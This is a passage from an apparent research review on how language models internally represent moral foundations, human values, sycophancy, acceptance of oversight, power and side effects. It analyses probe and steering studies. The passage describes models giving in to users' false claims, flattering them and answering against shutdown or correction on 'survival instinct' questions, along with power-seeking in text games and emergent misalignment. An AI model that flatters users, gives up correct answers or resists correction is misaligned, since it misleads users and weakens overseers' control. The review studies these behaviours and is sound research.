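In OLMo-2 1B, the directions for the six moral foundations had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer, and every pair had a positive cosine. The mean for unrelated non-moral concepts was 0.013. The study's count of five effective dimensions is the maximum possible, so the argument has to rest on the cosines, which are consistent with the foundations forming a cluster. A cosine of 0.26 means that about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six, and the rest is specific to one foundation or is noise. A larger OLMo model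 and a model with a different architecture had similar cosines.

It is less clear that the common part is moral. The non-moral concepts are unrelated, so their low cosine similarity shows that the method doesn't create overlap where there is none, but not what the six foundations have in common. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, so the common part may represent emotion rather than morality. A better control would be six emotional subjects that aren't moral, such as grief, stage fright and winning a race.

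The common part seems to form early in training. The mean cosine rose from 0.06 in the untrained model to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The 0.06 means little because the probes performed at chance on the untrained model and their directions were mostly noise. The model may first have learned to recognise moral text in general and then to tell its kinds apart.

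The study also refitted the directions in OLMo-2 7B on a second dataset, 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the original dataset had a mean cosine of 0.41 under the same method. The original direction for care was therefore more similar to the directions for other foundations in its own dataset than to the new direction for care. This is partly because there were only five new scenarios per foundation, and partly because directions within a dataset shared a set of neutral sentences, which raises their cosines. Even so, much of each direction must come from the particular sentences rather than the foundation.

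The study found no sign of the theory's two groups. At the layer where it reports every cosine, the average is 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. Liberty was closer to authority and loyalty (both 0.32) than to care (0.22) or fairness (0.24), perhaps because texts about oppression and obedience both deal with power. The formal test of the grouping could not have produced a significant result with any data, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10.

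The study also tested conflicts between foundations with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The study fitted a direction for each pair and measured how much of its squared length lies in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations. At the best layer for each pair, the average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for planes of foundations that the dilemma doesn't involve and 0.1% for a random direction. The model therefore represents a conflict between two foundations partly in terms of those foundations.

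There are simpler explanations for the other 88% than the study's interpretation, which is that the model represents "moral tension itself". The dilemmas are small stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements, and the study attributes part of the 88% to this difference in style. Each dilemma probe also had only 16 training pairs. Directions for a single foundation from two datasets shared at most 4% of their squared length, so an overlap of 12% is not surprisingly low for directions that come from different texts.

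### Separate foundations or one axis of harm

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, in 14 models from four families. They used about 200 scenarios per foundation. They computed a direction for each foundation as the difference in means between its scenarios and either those of the other foundations or scenarios that only break social conventions. Then they applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

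In all seven base models, every foundation's direction separated posts about that foundation from the breaches of convention, but only weakly. At the best layer, the two sets of scores were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.69 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Some weakness is expected because Reddit posts are much messier than the scenarios used to derive the directions.

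Yu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a plural view of morality from the view that it all reduces to harm, although they conclude that their results support the plural view. If a model had only one direction, for how serious a harm is, and all five foundation directions lay along it, each would still separate its own posts from mere breaches of convention. To support the plural view, the test would have to show, for example, that posts about loyalty score higher on the loyalty direction than posts about care do. Contrasting each foundation with the others doesn't solve the problem, because subtracting the other foundations' average removes anything that all five share. The directions would then look distinct even if each foundation were mostly harm with a small addition of its own. The cosines from the OLMo models are better evidence against a single axis, because the method behind them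 could have detected one.

The separation was already present in the base models, so it comes from ordinary text rather than safety training. The further training that produced the chat versions changed it differently in each family. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations, while in Qwen2.5-7B, the separation shrank for all five foundations.

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering along the foundation's direction also shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the steering strength. Steering with the ten SAE latents closest to that direction had an even larger effect in most of the cases that Yu and colleagues compared.

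### Schwartz's values and the search for a circle

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, derived value directions from a model's own replies. They collected about 26,000 real user questions that bear on Schwartz's values, sorted the replies by whether they expressed a given value, and took the difference in means between the two sets as the direction for that value. They did this once with the model answering normally and once with instructions to prioritise the value, then computed the axis that the two directions had most in common.

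In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components held 72.5% of the variance of these ten axes. Ten random directions would give about 22%, so the axes were much closer to a plane than expected by chance. The 72.5% comes from one layer of one model, and part of it could be an artefact, because the calculation that produces each common axis leaves its sign arbitrary. Han and colleagues describe how they set the sign of the axis for the difference between the two versions, but give no such rule for the common axis. If some axes came out reversed, anything all ten values share would look like variation between them, which would inflate the 72.5%.

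The order of the values hardly matched Schwartz's circle. Even after Han and colleagues rotated and scaled their axes to fit the circle as closely as possible, $R^2$ was 0.29, compared with 0.23 for random directions. In two other models, the fit was no better than random when rounded to two decimal places. Four broad groups of values fit better, at 0.60 to 0.71, but random directions also reached 0.53 to 0.56 because four points are easy to line up. The evidence that the values lie in a plane is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they follow Schwartz's circle.

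Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, found more of the circle. They used an extended list of 20 values, which puts neighbours 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a cosine of

$$T_{ab} = \cos(18^\circ \times k_{ab})$$

for values $a$ and $b$ that are $k_{ab}$ steps apart. For each value, they sampled 200 questions with one answer that expresses the value and one neutral answer. They computed a steering vector from these and subtracted the average of all 20 vectors. Then they measured how well the order of the remaining cosines matched the theory.

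In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 for differences in means and 0.51 for vectors from a method based on SAEs. The raw activations gave 0.22. After instruction tuning, the first two correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. The reported p-value for the best result, around $10^{-13}$, is too small, because the 190 cosines come from only 20 vectors and are not independent. Some of the correlation could also come from arguments in the source data that express several values, since neighbouring values would then share examples. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single value, the correlations fell but did not disappear.

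The correlation of 0.51 that Abootorabi and colleagues found suggests that the 20 vectors tend towards the circle. It doesn't show that they all lie in a two-dimensional plane, as they would if the match were perfect.

Their most useful result is that steering vectors optimised directly to change the model's answers worked about as well as the others, even though the geometry of these vectors had almost no relation to the circle (correlations of 0.03 to 0.12). The optimised vectors also had less predictable side effects. Steering towards a value with the differences in means tended to favour neighbouring values over opposed ones, but the optimised vectors showed little of this pattern. A direction can therefore produce the right answers about benevolence without representing how benevolence relates to other values.

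### From definitions to decisions

Neither list shows whether a model represents a single value compactly. A model might use one direction for the idea of curiosity and another for curious behaviour. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested this with ten values they chose, including patriotism, equality, curiosity, courage and rest. They trained probes only on abstract descriptions of each value, then applied the probes to stories and to written reasoning about decisions. In one story, which never uses the word "curiosity", children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it.

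In all six models, a value's probe responded more strongly to stories about that value than to stories about the other nine, and the same was true of the reasoning about decisions. This is good evidence that each value has a direction that covers both definitions and events. It also suggests that the probes detect more than whether a text is about values in general, since probes that detected only that would respond equally to all ten.

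Steering changed whether models judged a story relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose, but it didn't change their judgements about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" in the model. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, so steering had little room to change their judgements. The researchers had removed the stories and decisions about which the model was very certain, so the difference may only show that steering works when the model is unsure.

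### Why the counts disagree

The results for the six moral foundations and Schwartz's ten values differ less than they appear to, because they use different summaries. The foundations need five dimensions to reach 90% of their variance, so they seem to spread over as many dimensions as they can. The ten values lie close to a plane, with 72.5% of their variance on two components. The figure to compare with this is 40%, the share that two components would hold after centring if the six foundation directions were equally far apart. Ten axes with 72.5% of their variance on two components would need between three and seven dimensions to reach 90%, compared with five for the foundations.

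Noise explains part of the remaining gap. Each OLMo probe was trained on so few sentences that it has a large random part. The random parts of the six probes lie along six different dimensions, which pushes the count towards its maximum. Han and colleagues reduced noise by averaging over far more text, then reduced it further by keeping only what two versions of each direction had in common.

The texts also differ in that Schwartz's values compete with each other. A reply that tells someone to take the promotion and miss the family holiday puts achievement ahead of benevolence. Replies like it can therefore spread several values along one axis, from self to others. The foundation sentences contain no such trade-offs, because each one is compared only with a neutral counterpart.

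Centring matters most to the question of whether human values share a common core, because it removes what their vectors have in common. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average vector before computing cosines, so "opposed" values point in opposite directions only relative to the average value. If the six moral directions were equally far apart, the same step would turn their cosines of 0.26 into −0.2. Standard PCA, which was used for the 72.5% result, also subtracts the average. Neither Schwartz study can therefore show whether human values share a core.

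Only Abootorabi and colleagues applied the same method to both lists, computing directions for six foundations as well, from about 200 examples each. When they used differences in means, the average cosine was about 0.10 higher within the theory's two groups than between them, compared with 0.005 in OLMo-2 1B. They had more data and used a revised version of the theory, which drops liberty and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The groups may therefore exist in some models, but they are only weakly separated.

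### A core of value or a confusion of values

The probes in the OLMo study measure whether a text is about morality, because they compare moral sentences with neutral ones rather than good acts with bad ones. They therefore cannot test whether the core that the moral foundations share is a general direction for "good", which is an obvious candidate.

*Value Entanglement*, from February 2026, directly compares good with bad for moral, grammatical and economic value. The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral. They rewrote each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, which gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar vary independently. For a second set, they added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In a sentence about donating a kidney, for example, a nurse wears either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega.

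People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two sets of ratings. Many models were worse at separating them. The table shows how closely each model's ratings of grammar and economic value matched what they were meant to measure, and how closely they matched people's moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and retail price | Economic ratings and human moral ratings |
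|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. Moral content affected the models' grammar ratings, but their moral ratings barely responded to grammar or price and matched people's almost perfectly.

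The grammar result is more convincing than the price result. Nobody collected human ratings of economic value, so we don't know whether people would pass that test. The models also had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and selling counterfeit medicine or giving away a kidney has economic consequences. A model that took these into account would appear confused even if it wasn't.

The activations show a similar overlap. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 at an early layer and −0.80 at a middle one. Morality and price probably overlap differently at different layers, since a single "good" axis running through the whole model would not make the correlation change sign.

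The researchers tested whether the overlap affects the answers by reversing the part of each activation that lies along the moral direction. Simply removing that part had unreliable effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal raised the correlation between economic ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer, and made the grammar ratings more accurate. Moral information had therefore been interfering with both kinds of rating.

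In these models, the overlap looks more like a confusion between kinds of value than a core of moral value. Such a core should respond to good acts of every kind, including kindness, loyalty and fair dealing, but not to grammar or price. A direction that also lowers the grammar score of a cruel sentence is too broad to be that core, even if it takes up few dimensions. Liga and colleagues found that much the same attention heads produce verdicts on morality, manners and taste, which also suggests that models use some of the same components for different kinds of evaluation. This sharing need not cause mistakes if later layers can still distinguish which standard a question calls for.

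Some models appear to keep different kinds of value separate. The grammar ratings of Qwen3-32B and the two closed models in the table are almost independent of morality. But embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families, which turn text into vectors instead of answering questions, mix the kinds of value. The chat models may also mix them internally and correct for it in later processing.

The overlap appears in base models, so safety training can't be its only source. The researchers suspect it begins with ordinary language, where people call deeds, meals and sentences "good", and that training on human approval strengthens it. They also suspect a link with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. If a model represents many kinds of badness along nearby directions, training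 that moves it along one could also move it along the others. They have not yet tested this.

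## How models represent deference and impact

"Deference" and "impact" each cover several things that a model could represent separately. A chatbot defers when it accepts a shutdown order, and also when it tells a user that 18 − 12 is 5 because the user said so. Impact can mean how much is at stake or how much the model's answer changes the outcome. For example, a question about a drug dose has high stakes even if the doctor has already decided and the answer will change nothing.

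| Concept | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users | Siding with a user on a fact or an opinion | Probes and steering in several models |
| Acceptance of oversight | Letting people correct, change or stop the system | Steering vectors from multiple-choice questions |
| Stakes | How much good or harm could follow | Directions for utility, probability and risk |
| Power | Control over people or resources | Directions for ten kinds of power |
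| Side effects | What an action changes, compared with doing nothing | A formal definition |

### True and false agreement

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with a user or flattery of them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviors and looks for each in a model's activations. *Sycophantic agreement* is repeating a user's false claim, *genuine agreement* is repeating a true one, and *sycophantic praise* is lavish praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whatever the answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

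The questions were sums and simple factual questions, and the factual ones were adapted from Marks and Tegmark's statements. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction in Qwen3-30B on each of nine datasets, then found the main axis of the nine directions. In layers 2 to 10, the axes for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so the model had separated agreement from disagreement but not sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. In the middle layers, the directions also separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The axis for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with each of the other two at every layer.

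A model could show this pattern without a direction devoted to sycophancy. Suppose agreeing adds a vector $a$ to the activation and disagreeing subtracts $a$, while a true answer adds $t$ and a false one subtracts $t$. If the four combinations are equally common, the difference in means for sycophantic agreement is proportional to $a - t$, and the one for genuine agreement is proportional to $a + t$. The truth directions for statements with and without "not" have the same form, so the same formula gives the cosine between the two differences in means when $a$ and $t$ are at right angles.

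In early layers, where the model does not yet represent whether the answer is true, $t$ is close to zero, so the cosine is close to 1. A cosine of 0.07 only requires $a$ to be about 7% longer than $t$. The two "distinct" directions could therefore be two mixtures of an ordinary agreement direction and an ordinary truth direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

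This explanation may still be consistent with the failure of truth probes on sycophantic lies, because the two experiments used different replies. Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with a false claim in these tests unless the researchers steered it, so they must have written most of the sycophantic replies themselves, about facts the model knew. In Ying and colleagues' tests, the model switched its answer on its own and may have changed its belief.

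Steering tests whether the directions can change one behaviour without changing the others. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour over all layers, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
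| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These numbers are weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately, because a single direction for agreement would give the same result. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. Adding a single agreement direction would raise sycophantic agreement but could not raise genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement but could barely lower sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero. Steering still worked after the researchers removed the other behaviours' directions, but the same limits applied.

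The result for praise does not have this problem. Sycophantic agreement had plenty of room to rise if the praise direction also increased it, but it hardly rose in the Qwen models.

A harder test, using questions from TruthfulQA, gives better evidence on agreement because 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with a user's misinformation, which left room for sycophantic agreement to rise or fall. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. Results were mixed in longer conversations where users kept pressing a false belief. Steering along the sycophancy direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement direction, but the two directions increased the number of times the model changed sides by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Control over the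 two kinds of agreement is therefore partly separate at best, while praise seems entirely distinct from both.

### Giving in on facts and on opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself have distinct parts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and the assistant disagreed. The user then pushed back by saying something like "No, that's not right", and the model under test wrote the next reply. A language model labelled whether the model under test had given in. A human who checked 100 examples agreed with 88% of the labels.

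The researchers fitted a probe and a steering vector to each kind of giving in and tested them on both kinds. The steering effect is the largest percentage-point change in how often the model gave in.

| Model and subject | AUROC, probe from same kind | AUROC, probe from other kind | Effect, vector from same kind | Effect, vector from other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
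| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the vectors for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions have a cosine of 0.84, and each works almost equally well on both kinds. In Llama, their cosine is −0.11, and each carries over to the other kind much less. Yet in both models, a linear probe distinguishes sycophantic replies about facts from sycophantic replies about opinions with an AUROC of 1.00.

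A probe can separate facts from opinions perfectly even when the steering vector for giving in is the same for both. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when the model gives in and −1 when it holds firm, and the second is 1 for facts and −1 for opinions. The steering vector for facts is the activation for giving in minus the activation for holding firm, or (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). The vector for opinions is (1, −1) − (−1, −1), which is also (2, 0) because the second number cancels out. Gemma resembles this example. In Llama, giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion seem to move the activation in different directions, but a probe separates facts from opinions just as well.

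The separation is weak evidence about sycophancy in either model, because the same kind of probe also separated the replies in which the model kept its position, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The probes were probably detecting whether the conversation was about a fact or an opinion. Transfer is more useful evidence, as it was for truth.

Two vectors can share an effect even when their cosine is near zero, because later layers can respond to several directions. Llama's two vectors are almost at right angles, but each still changed how often the model gave in on the other kind of subject.

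Gemma's shared direction may partly represent stock phrases. Baez and colleagues took the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had written a phrase like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" or "You're right to push back". A simple classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies had an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, almost as good as the probes. A vector that makes Gemma open with such a phrase would probably also make it give in, whatever the subject. Word-only classifiers did less well on Llama's replies (0.88 and 0.84), so Llama's probes must detect somewhat more than phrasing.

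Using two vectors also reduced sycophancy in Llama a little more than using one. The lowest rates reached without spoiling the replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions with a single vector computed from both kinds of example, and 9% and 7% with separate vectors. Some of this gain may come from having more combinations of vector strengths to try.

### A few attention heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it give up a correct answer. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream predicted with 99.6% accuracy whether the model would switch to a wrong answer. Probes on single attention heads were accurate for only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers.

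Without steering, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers. Steering the residual stream along the direction of its near-perfect probe did not help (41.2%), but steering the selected heads lowered the rate to 34.4%. In Llama, steering the selected heads lowered the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering the heads along random directions lowered it to 42.7%.

Only the Llama result is convincing. The percentages match a test set of 164 questions, which means that Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without the intervention and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama abandoned about 44 of 85 without it and 21 of 84 with it. The intervention also worked on two other sets of questions, but the effect was only 1 to 8 percentage points.

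The selected heads attended mostly to the end of the conversation, which contains the user's objection and the model's apology, while other heads spread their attention more evenly. This suggests that a few heads bring the objection into the computation of the second answer. If so, sycophancy would be compact in that it involves few parts of the model, but it would not necessarily occupy few dimensions, since each head has its own direction.

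Genadi and colleagues also compared these directions with a truthfulness direction from earlier work. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate but did not make it keep to them under pressure. Steering against sycophancy had the opposite pattern. The cosine between the two directions averaged −0.22 across heads, so they were slightly opposed but mostly separate. Giving accurate answers and keeping to them under pressure therefore seem to depend on different directions.

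### Accepting oversight

An assistant that always agrees with its user may still be hard to correct. Researchers have studied acceptance of oversight mainly by asking models multiple-choice questions about it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used questions about changes to the model itself. In one, the user asks whether the model consents to talking less formally and with more slang. The researchers made two copies of each question, added the letter of the consenting answer to one and the letter of the refusing answer to the other, and recorded the model's activations at that letter. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over many questions to get a steering vector for corrigibility. They made another for "survival instinct" in the same way.

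The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer matching each behaviour, on 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Switching from subtracting the corrigibility vector to adding it moved the answers by 38 percentage points, while either adding or subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy. GPT-4 scored the 7B model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10 for corrigibility, and the average rose from 2.3 with the corrigibility vector subtracted to 4.7 with it added. Vectors from the base model also worked on the chat model, especially in layers 10 to 15, so at least part of what they represent comes from ordinary text rather than training to be an assistant.

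These averages hide a lot of variation between questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each question separately, for 40 behaviours in two models. For some behaviours, the vector pushed almost half of the answers the wrong way. Corrigibility was among the more steerable behaviours. The effect on most of its questions clustered around one fairly high value, but the spread was still wide.

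Corrigibility was also easier to steer when the corrigible option was B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vector. Balancing removes the average difference between A and B from the vector, but the model can still respond more strongly when one letter is the target.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines why some behaviours are easier to steer than others, using 36 of these question sets and Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. It worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two kinds of answer with little overlap. Corrigibility steers comparatively well, so its direction is probably more consistent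 than most, though this is an inference from two studies rather than a direct measurement.

A stable vector is not evidence of a consistent direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that for most behaviours, a vector from 150 questions had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500. But averaging can make a vector stable even when the questions hardly agree. If any two questions' differences have a cosine of $\lambda$, the average over $N$ questions has a cosine of about

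$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)/N}}$$

with the average over an unlimited number. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $N = 150$, this is 0.97. Yet the difference for a single question has a cosine of only $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32, with the same average. The vector is easy to estimate and still a poor description of what happens on any one question.

The direction also depends on the prompts used to find it. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour with seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, partly because they read the activations at different tokens. On average, the seven kinds of vector steered about equally well. A model may have many directions that make it accept a change but none that represents accepting oversight in general.

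The corrigibility questions test a mild form of oversight because the changes they propose are harmless, such as speaking in slang or replacing one goal with an equally neutral one. Oversight matters most when a system would lose something by accepting it, such as when a shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. Corrigible answers also often agree to a request, so the vector may partly represent saying yes. Questions such as "Would you object to being shut down?" would help separate corrigibility from saying yes, because the corrigible answer is no.

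Corrigibility and survival instinct offer another test of whether acceptance of oversight is a single dimension. If it is, the survival vector should point roughly opposite to the corrigibility vector. Steering with the survival vector on the corrigibility questions could show this, whereas steering with each vector on its own questions cannot. The evidence would be stronger if the survival vector changed the answers as much as the corrigibility vector does.

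### Stakes and power

In an early attempt to find directions related to impact, Zou and colleagues (2023) gave a Llama 2 model scenarios and asked it how much of a concept each contained. They then took the main axis of variation in the model's activations at the end of the prompt. For utility, the scenarios came in pairs, one better for the person in it than the other. The first of ten principal components explained far more of the variance than any other, which suggests that the model represents utility compactly.

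That component may represent how pleasant a text is rather than how good an outcome is. To test steering, the researchers had the model complete unfinished scenarios and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the completions became more positive, but a direction for cheerful language would also pass that test. The results also depended heavily on the method used to find the direction. Logistic regression was the most accurate at identifying the better scenario, but steering with its direction had almost no effect on the text. The difference in means did best overall when the researchers combined accuracy, steering and the loss of accuracy after removing the direction.

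Zou and colleagues studied power using scenarios that people had ranked by how much power someone had. The scenarios covered ten kinds of power, such as military, economic and expert power, and the researchers computed a direction for each. A direction that correctly ranks military scenarios could be specific to armies or shared with wealth and expertise, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents power as one thing. Answering that would take a transfer test like those used for truth, which would check whether the direction for one kind of power also ranks scenarios about another.

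Recognising power in a scenario also differs from seeking it. To reduce power-seeking, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights that shift the activations, then had the model play 30 text-based games. In the 7B model, the average power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and the score for immoral acts from 100.2 to 93.5, with almost no change in the game reward. In the 13B model, the power score fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and the immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction raised the power score by only 1.8 points in the 7B model and 0.1 in the 13B model. Because the power and immorality scores fell together, the experiment does not show that the model can avoid power separately from avoiding bad behaviour in general.

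Risk offers a more interesting possibility, which is that a model might build one concept from two others. Zou and colleagues defined the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s'\mid s,a)}\big[\max(0,-U(s'))\big],$$

where $s'$ is a possible outcome, $P$ is its probability and $U$ is its utility. An action with a 10% chance of an outcome worth −50 and a 90% chance of one worth 5 has a risk of 5, because good outcomes do not offset bad ones.

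They had another model write five likely consequences of each action, scored these with the directions for utility and probability, and put the scores into the formula. The results correlated with scores from a separate risk direction, particularly in early layers. If a model computes risk this way, it would not need a separate dimension for risk until it combines utility and probability.

The correlation is weak evidence that the model does this, because the researchers combined the probabilities and utilities outside it. A scenario that sounds dangerous would score low on utility and high on risk even if the model ignored probability. Giving all five consequences equal probability in the formula would help test this. If the correlation stayed the same, the probability direction would have contributed nothing to it.

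Probes can also target stakes directly, as McKenzie and colleagues did in 2025 for high-stakes conversations. Successful detection would not show how many dimensions a model uses to represent stakes. It also would not distinguish conversations where a lot could go wrong from those where the model's own action would make things worse.

### Side effects and the comparison with doing nothing

Low impact, as theorists define it, depends on that last distinction. Nayebi's impact score compares the assistant's expected value for each side goal before and after it acts. Suppose the side goals are a working off switch and an intact backup, both certain at first, and the assistant clears disk space in a way that has a 40% chance of deleting the backup. The expected values go from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0.6, and the score is minus the average size of these changes, or −0.2. An assistant that gained a useful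 backup would lose points too, because the score penalises changes in either direction.

This score extends an earlier proposal, attainable utility preservation, to assistants that are unsure about the state of the world. Nayebi also simplifies the comparison by defining doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the present rather than what would otherwise have happened. For example, suppose a server is about to overheat, and keeping it running is one of the side goals. If the assistant writes a report while the server fails, it gets a penalty for the failure, even though the server would also have failed if the assistant had done nothing. If it saves the server instead, it gets no penalty for changing what would have happened.

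Neither Zou and colleagues' experiments nor Nayebi's proofs test whether a language model represents either form of comparison with inaction. Zou and colleagues' risk formula averages over the outcomes of one action and doesn't include what would happen without it. Nayebi's proofs assume an assistant that already has an impact score, either exact or learned with some error.

The comparison also need not be compact, even though its result is a single number. With $k$ side goals, a model has to track $2k$ expected values, one with the action and one without it for each goal. It could store the final score along one direction and spread these values over many.

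Minimal pairs could test for such a representation. In one story, an assistant restarts a database and users lose an hour of work. In the other, the same thing happens, but the database was about to crash and lose the same hour anyway. The action and the loss are identical, so a probe for harm or power could reasonably give both stories the same score, but a representation of side effects has to distinguish them. A third story, in which an unrelated system was about to crash, would check whether a probe had only learned to detect impending crashes. If a direction found using database stories also distinguished such pairs about money, medicine and the assistant's own off switch, that would be the first sign of a general representation of impact.

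## What sparse autoencoder features show

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to be the most direct way to count the features that represent a concept, because people can inspect their latents one at a time. A concept is compact in this sense if one latent fires (takes a value above zero) on all its cases and on nothing else. Some ordinary topics, such as Italy, come close. Nobody seems to have shown the same for truth, harm or deception, although about ten latents may be enough to detect harassment.

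### How the size of an SAE changes the count

For an activation $x$, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write an SAE's latents $f$ and the rebuilt activation $\hat x$ as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that one latent contributes. A typical training loss is

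$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the use of latents. Some SAEs replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many latents can fire. For example, the SAE for GPT-4o in Tillman and Mossing (2025), *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, has about 512,000 latents, of which 64 can fire on each token during training.

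This loss does not reward a latent for matching a human concept. Suppose a model represents ten topics and falsity, each along its own direction, with all the directions at right angles to one another. A true statement's activation is the vector for its topic, $t_i$, and a false statement's is $t_i + F$, where $F$ is the vector for falsity. A probe along $F$ then separates true statements from false ones perfectly. The table compares three SAEs that all reconstruct every activation exactly.

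| Latents in the SAE | What the latents stand for | Latents that fire only on false statements | Average sum of latents | AUROC of the best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Ten topics and falsity | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
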